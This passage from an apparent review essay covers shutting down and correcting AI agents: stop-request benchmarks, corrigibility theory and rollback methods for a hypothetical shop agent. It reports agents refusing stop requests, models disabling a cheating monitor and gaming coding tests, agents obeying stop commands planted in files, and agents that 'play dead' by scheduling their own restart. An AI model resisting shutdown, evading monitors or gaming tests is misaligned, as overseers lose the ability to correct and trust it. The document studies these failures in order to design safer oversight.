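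If agents refused mainly because they were trying to finish the task, refusals should become more common towards the end. On SWE-bench, the refusal rate rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. On Terminal-Bench, the rate peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% by the end. Much of that fall came from Qwen, which often dismissed early requests as suspicious but did so less often later. On SWE-chat, the rate barely changed. These results measure how far through the recorded messages the request arrived, so they don't show how often agents refuse after a given number of hours.

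### Obeying the wrong order

An agent has good reason to distrust a message telling it to stop, because anyone who can put text in front of the agent could have written it. Biyani and colleagues ran the same requests on the two benchmarks without a trusted operator or a signature to check. They also hid one of the requests in files and database results the agent would read while working, where obeying it would be a mistake. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

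| Model | Refused, signature available | Refused, no signature | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Without signatures, most models handled only one kind of stop request well, genuine or planted. Qwen and Fable 5 almost never obeyed planted requests but often ignored genuine ones. Gemini nearly always stopped for genuine requests but usually stopped for planted ones too. DeepSeek came closest to handling both correctly. The figures in the last column are rough because each model received only 32 planted requests, all with the same wording.

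Signatures clearly help with genuine requests, but it isn't certain that checking them is the reason. GPT-5.6-Sol successfully checked a signature in only 7% of the Terminal-Bench tests, yet it refused almost no requests. For some models, being told that a request is signed may be enough, which would be a weakness because an attacker can make the same claim. All the signed requests in the main tests were genuine, so an agent that believed any message labelled as signed would have scored just as well.

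A false stop can do damage while an agent's earlier actions are still taking effect. If a customer's reply to the shop contained a fake stop command, the agent might stop after queueing 400 refunds and before telling anyone it had doubts about them. This is a strong reason to send stop commands through the harness, where text in a customer's email can't imitate them.

### What a willingness test leaves out

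ShutdownMod measures whether an agent is willing to stop, but not the state it leaves its work in. Biyani and colleagues replayed recordings and blocked every further task command, so stopping could not interrupt a live process or damage anything outside. An agent that had queued $6,000 in wrong refunds and scheduled a harmful job for 02:00 would get full marks for stopping, even if it mentioned neither.

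The scoring could even penalise the better response. If the shop's agent answered a stop request by asking for one minute to pause the refunds, the test would count this as a refusal. That is reasonable for these tests, because most of the requests demanded an immediate end to all activity. But an overseer who wants the agent to halt at a safe point, or to clean up first, needs to know whether it is asking for time to make things safe or to finish the job. A useful extension would be to run the agent on a live copy of the shop, send the stop request and then examine the queue, the scheduler and the helper.

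The low refusal rates might also understate how often the models would refuse in real use, if they behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models, acting as judges, put the average probability that a transcript was a test at 95% for SWE-bench, 98% for Terminal-Bench and 79% for SWE-chat. They gave transcripts of real use about the same probability as SWE-chat. The refusal rate on SWE-chat was between the other two, so there is no sign that recognising a test greatly reduced refusals, but the judges' estimates don't show what the tested models noticed. The tests also couldn't detect an agent that persuades its overseer never to send the request to stop.

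### Changing the instructions instead

At 9:40 the overseer could also leave the agent running and tell it the correct discount rule. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how well agents handle this kind of change. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum.

For each task, a model split the original request into an incomplete or mistaken first version and a later message that completed or corrected it. The message could add, revise or retract a requirement, and the researchers checked by hand that the agent needed it to get the right answer. They let an agent work on the first version, counted its actions, replayed the first 60% of them and then inserted the message. The agent continued from that point.

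When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 38%. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Qwen3 model and Mistral-Large-3 completed between about 22% and 30%. When the message made a revision, Opus completed 54%. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message. All six models date from 2025, so current ones probably do better.

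Zou and colleagues conclude that handling interruptions remains a bottleneck, but these figures alone can't establish that. Their comparison runs never receive the missing information, so the comparison shows only that agents used the message, not how often the same agents would have succeeded with the complete request from the start. Opus failed 45% of the tasks, perhaps largely because they were hard.

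The efficiency results are more encouraging, because agents seem to build on what they have already done instead of starting again. An added requirement changed the average number of actions by less than one in either direction, compared with runs that got no message. On tasks where Opus succeeded both with and without the message, it needed about two fewer actions with the message. The main increase was in the text the models wrote, which rose by 8% for Opus and 44% for Haiku. Much of Haiku's increase came from tasks that it failed with or without the message.

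Zou and colleagues also tried sending up to three messages in one run. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Each message supplied something the agent needed, and the runs with fewer messages were incomplete by design, so the increase doesn't show that interrupting an agent more often improves its work. The 42% is also lower than the 55% Opus achieved with a single addition. Corrections that arrive piecemeal may be harder to follow, although the wording of the requests also differed.

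These interruptions were milder than the one the shop needs, because they supplied missing information and were designed not to invalidate the agent's earlier progress. In the shop, the correction means that some of the 400 queued refunds are wrong.

In one of the failures in InterruptBench, an agent is comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changes the starting point. The agent can acknowledge the change but leave the old starting point in the website's form, so that it reports times for the wrong journey. The shop's agent could fail in the same way if it accepted the corrected rule and applied it to customers 401 to 1,000, but left the first 400 refunds in the queue. Its reply would look satisfactory, so the overseer would have to check the payment queue before 18:00 to find out whether the correction had worked.

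## Formal conditions for an agent that can be stopped safely

Tests of stop requests only show how agents behave in the situations tested. Theorists have tried to state more general conditions under which an overseer could stop an agent at any moment without the stop itself doing harm. They mostly model an agent as always picking the action with the highest expected score on a numerical goal. Language models fit that description only loosely, so the theorems guarantee nothing about the shop's agent. They still help to show what an agent needs, beyond a willingness to stop, in order to be stopped safely.

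### Corrigibility

The usual starting point is Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, which includes at least four things:

- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least reports the fault.
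- It preserves their ability to correct it as it changes itself or creates new systems, so any helper agents it creates must be corrigible too.

By the last requirement, the shop's agent would fail if it stopped at once but its helper ignored the order.

Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that never has an incentive to resist correction than penalise it for resisting. They argue that a penalised agent would still have an incentive to avoid correction, and so would have a reason to look for methods the penalties don't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

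### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it misbehaves. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator unless it is indifferent to whether the person uses it.

Soares and colleagues worked this out for an agent that acts once, sees whether someone has pressed its shutdown button, and acts again. It has a normal goal, *U*ₙ, and a shutdown goal, *U*ₛ, which rewards it for shutting down. If shutting down is worth less to the agent than carrying on, it will give something up to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth more, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by misbehaving. The solution is to add a compensating term, *f*, to the shutdown goal. If *a* is the agent's first action,

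*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed; *a*],

where E means the expected value. The agent now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't pay anything to influence that. Once someone has pressed it, *f* is fixed, and the agent gets the most by shutting down.

Unfortunately, *f* also cancels out the agent's loss from any mess a shutdown would cause. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the control software for machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines halt safely when someone presses the button lowers the agent's score on its normal goal by 1 point out of 100, and prevents a loss of 1,000 points after a shutdown.

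| | Button not pressed | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Machines halt safely | 99 | 0 + 99 = 99 |
| Machines keep running | 100 | −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 |

The agent leaves the machines running because *f* cancels the loss exactly, and it would do the same if the loss were a million points. More generally, it has no reason to maintain equipment that matters only during a shutdown, or to make sure its helpers can stop.

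The compensation also rewards the agent for arranging to be shut down whenever things go badly. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The compensation is then also 10 points, so the agent expects 10 however the coin lands.

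A later version, causal indifference, avoids the machinery problem. The agent plans for both possible instructions while ignoring its influence on which one it will receive, so it has a reason to prepare for a stop and to avoid creating helpers that can't be stopped. But Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that the agent still has no incentive to keep the overseer properly informed.

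### Learning under repeated interruption

An agent that learns from rewards can also learn to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in. Trips outside therefore earn only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage the trips.

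Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's own actions, and not as an event in its surroundings. Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s*. After a step that earns a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, each method moves the old entry towards a target:

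- Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), taking the best action *a*′ available in *s*′
- Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), taking the action *a*′ that actually comes next

Sarsa learns from the agent's next action even when a person imposed it, so it lowers the value of places where people interrupt. Q-learning ignores the imposed action when it updates its values. Orseau and Armstrong prove that, under repeated interruption, Q-learning still converges on the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted. Standard Sarsa doesn't, but a modified version that replaces the imposed action in its updates with one drawn from the agent's own policy does.

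The proof requires the stop button to fail sometimes during learning, though less and less often, so that the agent can explore enough. It also requires that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible actions. A separate proof, for an idealised agent that nobody could build, drops the second condition. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, which are the methods developers mostly use to apply reinforcement learning to language models.

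The result also doesn't cover half-finished work, because a safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong note that if people interrupt an agent every night at 2 a.m., it should prepare its current tasks so that the interruption does little harm. They say this "may require a completely different solution".

A newer proposal has the same gap. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts with almost any goal and constructs a version that accepts correction. Each action includes a choice to accept or refuse a stop request. The agent's score for an action is

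(value under the original goal if it refused) + (a small bonus if it accepts).

Refusing carries no penalty, so the agent has no reason to take a detour to disable the button, and a small bonus for accepting makes that the better choice. The agent considers only this immediate score, so it gains nothing by staying in operation. An extension covers helper agents by penalising the creation of any that can't be corrected, provided the developers know which actions would create one.

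Hudson also tried the idea as a prompt. Three language models were given programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of runs. With the transformed goal in the prompt, that rate fell to 1%. They still cheated about nine times in ten, so accepting correction didn't make them behave well in the meantime.

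Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do significant damage before anyone requests a correction, and points to separate research on making agents act conservatively. He relies on the original goal to make shutdown harmless. That may be difficult because the agent values its actions as if it would refuse every stop, so a precaution that matters only after a stop is worth nothing to it unless the original goal rewards the precaution directly. Utility indifference and safe interruptibility have the same weakness. They remove the motive to resist a stop by having the agent plan as though there won't be one, which also removes the motive to prepare for it.

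### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define a property called shutdown instructability, which covers the state an agent leaves behind. In their model, the agent acts, a person decides whether to request a shutdown, and the agent responds. *H* = 0 means the person requests a shutdown, and *S* = 0 means the agent and all its helpers have shut down. *U* is the value of the outcome to the person, with zero as neutral. An agent is beneficial if E[*U*] ≥ 0. A long run is a series of such problems, one for each step. For the shop's agent at 9:40, the action in the model is everything it has done since 9:00.

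Shutdown instructability has three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If the person requests a shutdown, the agent and its helpers certainly shut down. The "do" means that this holds even where the person wouldn't normally make the request.
- **Vigilance:** if E[*U* | *i*] < E[*U*ₛ₌₀ | *i*], then *H* = 0. Here *i* is what the person knows, and *U*ₛ₌₀ is the value of the outcome if the agent shuts down. The person requests a shutdown whenever, given what they know, it would be better than letting the agent proceed. They may also request one when it isn't needed.
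- **Caution:** E[*U*ₛ₌₀] ≥ 0. On average, shutting down leaves the person no worse off than the neutral level.

Vigilance describes the person, but the agent is responsible for it too, since it could undermine the person's judgement by lying or withholding information.

The proof that such an agent is beneficial is short. Suppose the person knows *i*. If shutting down would be better than continuing, a vigilant person requests it and an obedient agent complies, so the result is the value of shutting down. If shutting down wouldn't be better, letting the agent continue is at least as good. In both cases, the expected outcome is no worse than shutting down. Averaging over everything the person might know gives

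E[*U*] ≥ E[*U*ₛ₌₀] ≥ 0.

The second inequality is the caution condition. Without it, the proof shows only that the person does at least as well as they would by shutting the agent down, which is a weak guarantee if the agent has made shutdown disastrous. Carey and Everitt want to close this loophole. Without disobeying or lying, an agent could make shutdown so harmful that a sensible person would never ask for it.

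The three conditions don't rule out every kind of manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Such an agent could satisfy the definition because the benefit outweighs the harm.

### The cost of stopping at 9:40

The shop's agent could unintentionally become too costly to stop. Suppose all 400 queued refunds are wrong and only the agent can cancel them in time, because nobody else has their reference numbers. The payment company charges 50 cents per cancellation, or $200 in total. For now, this example leaves out the emails and the scheduled job, and it counts the shop's position before the agent started as zero.

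| What happens to the refunds at 18:00 | Stop at 9:40 | Let the agent cancel first | Must a vigilant overseer stop it? | Is the agent cautious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They settle unless someone cancels them | −$6,000 | −$200 | No | No |
| They lapse unless someone confirms them | $0 | −$200 | Yes | Yes |

If the refunds settle by default, the overseer does better by letting the agent continue, so not stopping it is consistent with vigilance. The agent may also be obedient, but it violates caution because stopping it would cost $6,000, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the shop will avoid a loss.

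If the refunds lapse by default, stopping costs nothing and caution holds again. The overseer should now stop the agent immediately, since letting it cancel the refunds would waste $200. The agent is no more willing to stop than before; only the payment system's default has changed. An unsent draft differs from a delayed email in the same way, since only the email goes out if nobody acts. A scheduler could likewise drop the 02:00 job unless someone renewed it after the agent stopped.

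This also has drawbacks. If some customers really are owed $15, their refunds will lapse too unless somebody remembers to confirm them. For some work, stopping by default is dangerous. Carey and Everitt mention a system that runs an electricity network, which would have to hand back control before switching off.

The refusal rates that Biyani and colleagues measured are evidence only about the obedience condition. A queued refund or a scheduled job is not a helper agent, so only the caution condition covers the harm it does after a shutdown.

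The caution formula has two weaknesses in practice. First, it depends on where someone sets zero. If the overseer at 9:40 treats the $6,000 as already lost and measures from there, the same agent passes, so the overseer needs to fix the neutral level before the run starts. Second, the formula uses an average. If stopping the agent leaves the shop $100 better off in 99 runs out of 100 and $6,000 worse off in the remaining run, the average gain is $39, and the agent counts as cautious. Carey and Everitt allow for a measure of value that gives large losses extra weight, but somebody has to choose the weight.

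### What the overseer wants and knows

Vigilance and caution both refer to *U*, which represents what the person truly values. Nobody can write that down completely. Carey and Everitt point out that if developers could, they could build an agent to pursue it, and instructions would be much less useful. For a refund queue, dollars are a reasonable substitute, though they leave out the customers' trust. More generally, developers would have to approximate the conditions. AI advisers could help the overseer stay vigilant by debating a plan's merits, and penalties for side effects, covered two sections later, might encourage caution.

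Vigilance also depends on what the overseer knows, and an overseer who knows very little can still be vigilant. Suppose the refunds lapse by default, a good run is worth $500 to the shop, and one run in 50 contains a misread rule that will cost $6,000 if nobody catches it. An overseer who never reads the log expects 0.98 × $500 − 0.02 × $6,000 = $370 from letting each run finish, so never stopping the agent counts as vigilant. An overseer who reads the log at 9:40 and stops the bad runs expects $490. Reading it after the refunds have settled is too late to gain the extra $120. The theorem holds in all these cases, but it guarantees only a good average given what the overseer knew at the time, and a long detection lag means the overseer knew less.

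Missing information can also give a well-meaning agent a reason to bypass its overseer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that wants exactly what a perfectly rational person wants but has seen different evidence. In one example, the person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system the computer has. The agent knows only whether the available code is old or new. The table gives the value of running the code for each combination of operating system and code version. All four combinations are equally likely.

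| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks first, the person does best by approving only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the agent instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So the agent does better by sometimes taking the decision away from the person, even though both want the same thing.

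If the agent can tell the person everything it has seen, it can leave every decision to the person without making the outcome worse. But Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the person only some additional information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, made the agent defer less. Their model assumes that asking the person has no drawbacks and that there is only one decision, so it doesn't show how often this would happen with real agents. The result does suggest that a short summary of a long log might not make an agent easier to control.

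The overseer must also be able to recognise a safe state. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) models shutdown as reaching a state that the agent can't leave, and counts only harmless shutdowns. The paper proves that if nearly optimal agents reach such a state quickly in one environment, they will do so almost as quickly in a very similar one. The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles a safe one but can be left. For example, an agent might halt at 09:40 after scheduling a job to restart itself at 02:00.

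Both obedience and vigilance must hold with certainty, which seems unrealistic for people who approve most dangerous commands put in front of them. Carey and Everitt show why they set the bar so high. If either condition ever fails, there is some possible set of human values under which the person ends up worse off than if the agent had shut down. That proof allows the loss from a single failure to be as large as necessary. If the loss has a limit, so does the damage. Suppose vigilance fails in a share *m* of cases and each failure costs at most *L* more than shutting down would have. Then

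E[*U*] ≥ E[*U*ₛ₌₀] − *mL*.

If failures occur in 1% of cases and at most $6,000 is at stake, the guarantee weakens by $60 a run. Spending limits and small batches reduce *L*, the maximum amount at stake, and may be easier to achieve than perfect attention.

Carey and Everitt consider an alternative for when nobody is watching the agent. Under this condition, called shutdown alignment, the agent stops whenever it should, without waiting for a request. Combined with caution, this also makes the agent beneficial. But an agent could meet this condition while ignoring instructions, as long as it correctly guessed what the person wanted, so the person would have less control if the guess was wrong.

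### Whether the duty to stop should depend on circumstances

Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience has no exceptions. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, limits the requirement to particular circumstances, *C*, because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. In *C*, the agent must shut down on request and must not try to prevent the request. Otherwise it should pursue its goals competently.

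Thorstad examines the argument that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad, so he sets *C* to cases where the agent's actions would lead to such a catastrophe. He argues that resistance to shutdown in harmless tasks is weak evidence about those cases. An agent that would rather keep working may still prefer to stop once someone asks, just as his dog would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing could go badly, which an agent that cares about the outcome should take into account.

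Thorstad also warns that making agents indifferent to shutdown can make them less useful. He cites a training method by Cullen and colleagues that teaches agents to have no preference about how long a run lasts. In a simple game, an agent can press a button to extend play from two moves to five and collect more coins. An agent trained to be fully neutral presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra moves would bring. That loss may be acceptable if it prevents a catastrophe, but Thorstad thinks researchers should first establish how likely agents are to resist shutdown when it matters.

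When the shop's refunds settle by default, requiring the agent to always stop at once costs $5,800 more than letting it cancel them before stopping. This gives some support to the idea that circumstances matter.

But somebody has to decide whether the circumstances apply. If the agent decides, the mistake that makes a stop necessary can also lead it to conclude that no stop is needed. At 9:40 the shop's agent believes that its refunds are correct, and no settled payment or customer complaint has shown otherwise yet. A request from the overseer should make it less confident, but perhaps not by much if it thinks the overseer has barely read the log. Developers would also struggle to test whether an agent could recognise a catastrophe in advance.

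Thorstad doesn't propose that agents doing ordinary work should choose which requests to obey, so this objection applies to extending his definition, not to his argument about extinction. The overseer can still take account of circumstances without giving the agent that choice. At 9:40 the overseer could order either an immediate halt or a halt after cancelling the refunds, and the agent would have to obey either order. If the refunds lapsed by default, the immediate halt would cost nothing, and the shop would need no exception.

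## Undoing partly finished work

After the overseer stops the shop's agent at 9:40, someone has to deal with the 802 actions it has already taken. Most methods for dealing with an agent's past actions borrow from databases.

### Sagas and compensating actions

A database usually groups related changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. It often blocks other users from the affected records until the transaction ends, which is fine for a fraction of a second but not for a job that takes hours. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job into a saga, a series of short transactions that each take effect immediately. Every step has a compensating action, which makes up for that step if the job later fails.

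A successful job runs *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating steps *C*₃, *C*₂ and *C*₁. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, a program that has opened an account and placed an order on it has to cancel the order before it can close the account. In a saga, other people can see each step's result and act on it before the job ends, so compensation may reach an acceptable state but not the original one.

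*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to groups of agents. The system records what each operation did, how to reverse it and which other operations depend on it, because a model can lose track of its early steps during a long run. If a flight reservation fails, the system follows those dependencies to the hotel and train bookings that no longer make sense, and cancels them.

A saga would only partly help the shop, because compensation starts when a step fails. The agent had misread the discount rule, but by 9:40 every step it had taken had succeeded. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) explains that sagas suit systems whose possible failures developers can list in advance, but an agent can follow a bad plan while every call reports success.

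Undoing the steps in reverse order is also wrong for the emails. The agent queued each customer's refund and then emailed the customer, so a saga would correct the email before anyone had worked out the right refund.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. One agent detects a fault, another looks for the cause, and a third attempts a repair. STRATUS measures severity as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. It records the starting state, lets the repair agent run up to 20 commands, and then compares the severity before and after. If severity has risen, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent. A temporary rise during the repair doesn't trigger an undo. For example, moving work off a faulty machine might raise severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to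 9, which counts as a success.

STRATUS can guarantee that a repair never leaves things worse only if it can undo its actions exactly, so it refuses commands it can't reverse or substitutes ones it can, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. On two sets of test faults, its repair success rate was at least 1.5 times that of the best earlier agents. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to undoing and retrying, although STRATUS also divided the work differently from the other agents.

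The guarantee wouldn't hold in the shop, for two reasons. STRATUS lets only one of its own agents change the system at a time, but a colleague could still edit prices by hand. STRATUS also measures severity as soon as the last command finishes, so it would keep a job scheduled for 02:00 because the job sets off no alerts at 9:40.

### Returning to a checkpoint

The harness can return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state, instead of compensating for each step. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working files together each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the context and files from that checkpoint, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

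They tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed to meet. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 completed the tasks.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Rewinding without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Rewinding without restoring the context | 65.9% |
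| Rewinding without the notes | 51.2% |

Rewinding the context without rewinding the files did worse than not rewinding at all. The agent then works from a context that no longer matches the files. The shop would face the same problem if the overseer cut the agent's context back to 9:00 and changed nothing else.

One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. The agent had to repair a software library and then run a program that catalogued image files, six of them deliberately damaged for testing. With the wrong setting, the program overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent without rewinding couldn't recreate the originals exactly. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the damaged files each time but lost its repairs to the library, and failed after 26 restarts. An agent using AgentRewind returned to the point before it ran the program, kept the repairs and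 finished the task.

The gain of 25.6 percentage points probably overstates what most users would get. Zhuang and colleagues built the tasks around ordinary operations that destroy information, where a checkpoint helps most. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, rewinding raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%. In the main tests, the agent also found out promptly when something was wrong, so the results don't show what happens when an error is discovered the next day.

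An agent can roll back too often or too far. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let the agent request a rollback but leave the decision to a separate reviewer, which also inspects the run at intervals. If the reviewer agrees, a selector looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, so as to keep as much good work as possible.

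The method beat the best alternative by an average of 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the model, across simulated household tasks, science experiments and general research questions. For two of the three models, an earlier rollback method, GA-Rollback, did worse than an agent with no recovery. GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per science task, while the new method did so about once.

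As with AgentRewind, the agent needed both the restored state and the lessons from the failed attempt. On the science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67.9% of the time without recovery, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with written lessons alone and 76.8% with both. Yu and colleagues leave statements about the abandoned state out of the lessons, because they may be false after the rollback. For example, if an agent rolls back to before it picked up a key, "the key is behind the door" is still useful, but "I have the key" is wrong.

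The agent does, however, need to keep its record of effects outside the restored system. After the shop's harness returns the agent to its 9:00 state, the agent still needs to know that it has emailed 400 customers, because the restore doesn't undo those emails.

### The restored agent that pays twice

Like the Caper system's snapshots, AgentRewind's checkpoints can't undo anything outside the agent's workspace. AgentRewind doesn't rerun the steps before the checkpoint, so it won't repeat their outside effects. But the agent will then redo the steps after the checkpoint, with no record in its restored context that it has already done them. If the shop restored its agent to 9:00 with the corrected rule, the agent could email the same 400 customers again and queue a second set of refunds on top of the first $6,000.

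The usual precaution, a reference number on each request, works only if the repeated request carries the same number. In *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent made payments through a simulated bank that checked for duplicates. When the harness restored the agent to a point before the payment, the agent wrote a new reference number and the bank paid again. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

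The harness should therefore create the number from facts that won't change, such as the order number and the purpose of the refund, and should keep its record of completed payments outside anything it restores. Zheng and colleagues propose having a second model compare each new request with that record. If the request means the same thing as an earlier one, the agent receives the earlier result instead of paying again. They haven't built this yet, and the second model could misjudge a request.

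A stable reference number helps only if the service checks it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a related failure, in which an outside service carries out a request but its confirmation never arrives. Agents completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. When those successful runs were matched with runs that lost the confirmation, only 46.7% still ended correctly. Simply retrying produced duplicate effects in 53.3% of trials.

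Stable reference numbers reduced that only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 services in the test checked them. Those three had no duplicates. The main tests used two small Llama models, and the harness made the retries automatically, so the duplicates reflect harness design more than how well a strong model would recover. Still, Sah and colleagues found that newer commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

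A developer's framework (the ready-made software used to build a harness) may not prevent repeats. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested specific versions of five frameworks. LangGraph avoided repeating completed work after a planned pause but repeated some of it after a crash. CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. Khan also had several processes resume the same paused approval at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action, so a batch of refunds approved once could in principle be paid several times.

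Most of this evidence comes from test systems. Aside from studies of agents that run cloud services, the survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found only one study of such reliability practices for agent applications in production.

### Adapting to a changed instruction

Restoring a checkpoint raises the question of how far back to go. Zhai and colleagues, whose classes of reversible, compensable and irreversible actions have run through the discussion so far, offer a rule for the case where a user changes the instructions partway through. They define the cost of adapting as

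adaptation cost = cost of compensation + work thrown away.

Their Earliest-Conflict Rollback rule works in three steps:

1. Starting from the beginning of the log, find the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. Call its position *i*.
2. Cut the agent's context back to step *i* − 1, and reverse or compensate for everything from step *i* onwards. (An irreversible action needs some other fallback.)
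3. Plan the rest of the task from there.

The best point to roll back to is just before the first conflict. Rolling back to a later point would leave the conflicting action in place, and going back any further would mean compensating for at least as many actions and discarding at least as much work.

They tested the rule on StreamBench, whose three tasks are planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. Each task takes 12 to 15 steps and uses simulated tools. In one run, the agent had already emailed a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead. A language model scored the quality of the final result from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent.

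| Response to the change | Quality | Earlier actions discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,000 |
| Earliest-Conflict Rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 137,000 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 117,000 |
| Tell the agent, but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

The full restart discarded 14.6 times as many actions as the rule, with no statistically significant difference in quality. That ratio depends heavily on when the change arrived. It always came immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, and Zhai and colleagues wrote it to contradict that action. The rule therefore had about one action to discard, while the restart also discarded eight steps of harmless preparation. In separate simulations without a language model, they varied the timing. When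 the change came after all the compensable and irreversible actions, the rule discarded 2.1 actions and the restart 7.7, a ratio of under four.

The rule discarded fewer actions than restarting but used 17% more tokens. The quality result also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, restarting 2.48 and ignoring the change 2.08. So the experiment shows that the rule preserves earlier work, but not that it reliably gives a better result.

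Nor does it establish that a low reversibility ratio makes a task harder to adapt, even leaving aside that the ratio ignores how often the agent uses each tool. In StreamBench, the rule's quality score fell from 3.70 when every tool was reversible to 2.84 at a ratio of 0.5, then rose slightly to 2.92 at 0.25. At the two lowest ratios, the agent did at least as well if nobody undid anything. (The scores in this breakdown don't average out to the headline scores, so they deserve some caution.)

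The proof has a more basic limit, because it compares only rollbacks to a single earlier point. It doesn't consider undoing one action while keeping the good ones that came after it.

Suppose the shop's misread rule led to wrong refunds for 100 of the 400 customers, starting with the fifth. The single-point rule requires going back to just before that customer and cancelling all 396 refunds from there on. At the 50 cents per cancellation used earlier, that costs $198, and the agent then has to queue 296 correct refunds again. Cancelling only the 100 wrong refunds costs $50 and avoids sending 296 people a confusing email about a refund that was correct.

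Selective undoing requires somebody to work out which actions were wrong, and the actions have to be independent of each other. Refunds to different customers are plausibly independent, but a chain of edits to one program is much less likely to be, since a later edit may depend on an earlier one. SagaLLM's record of dependencies could help to tell these cases apart if it is complete.

The rule could also undo too little. It covers only conflicts among compensable and irreversible actions, on the assumption that the agent can sort out reversible ones when it plans again. If the shop's agent changed the price table before it queued any refunds, the rule would go back only to the fifth customer, and the wrong prices would stay in place unless the agent noticed them itself.

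### When restoring the original state destroys other work

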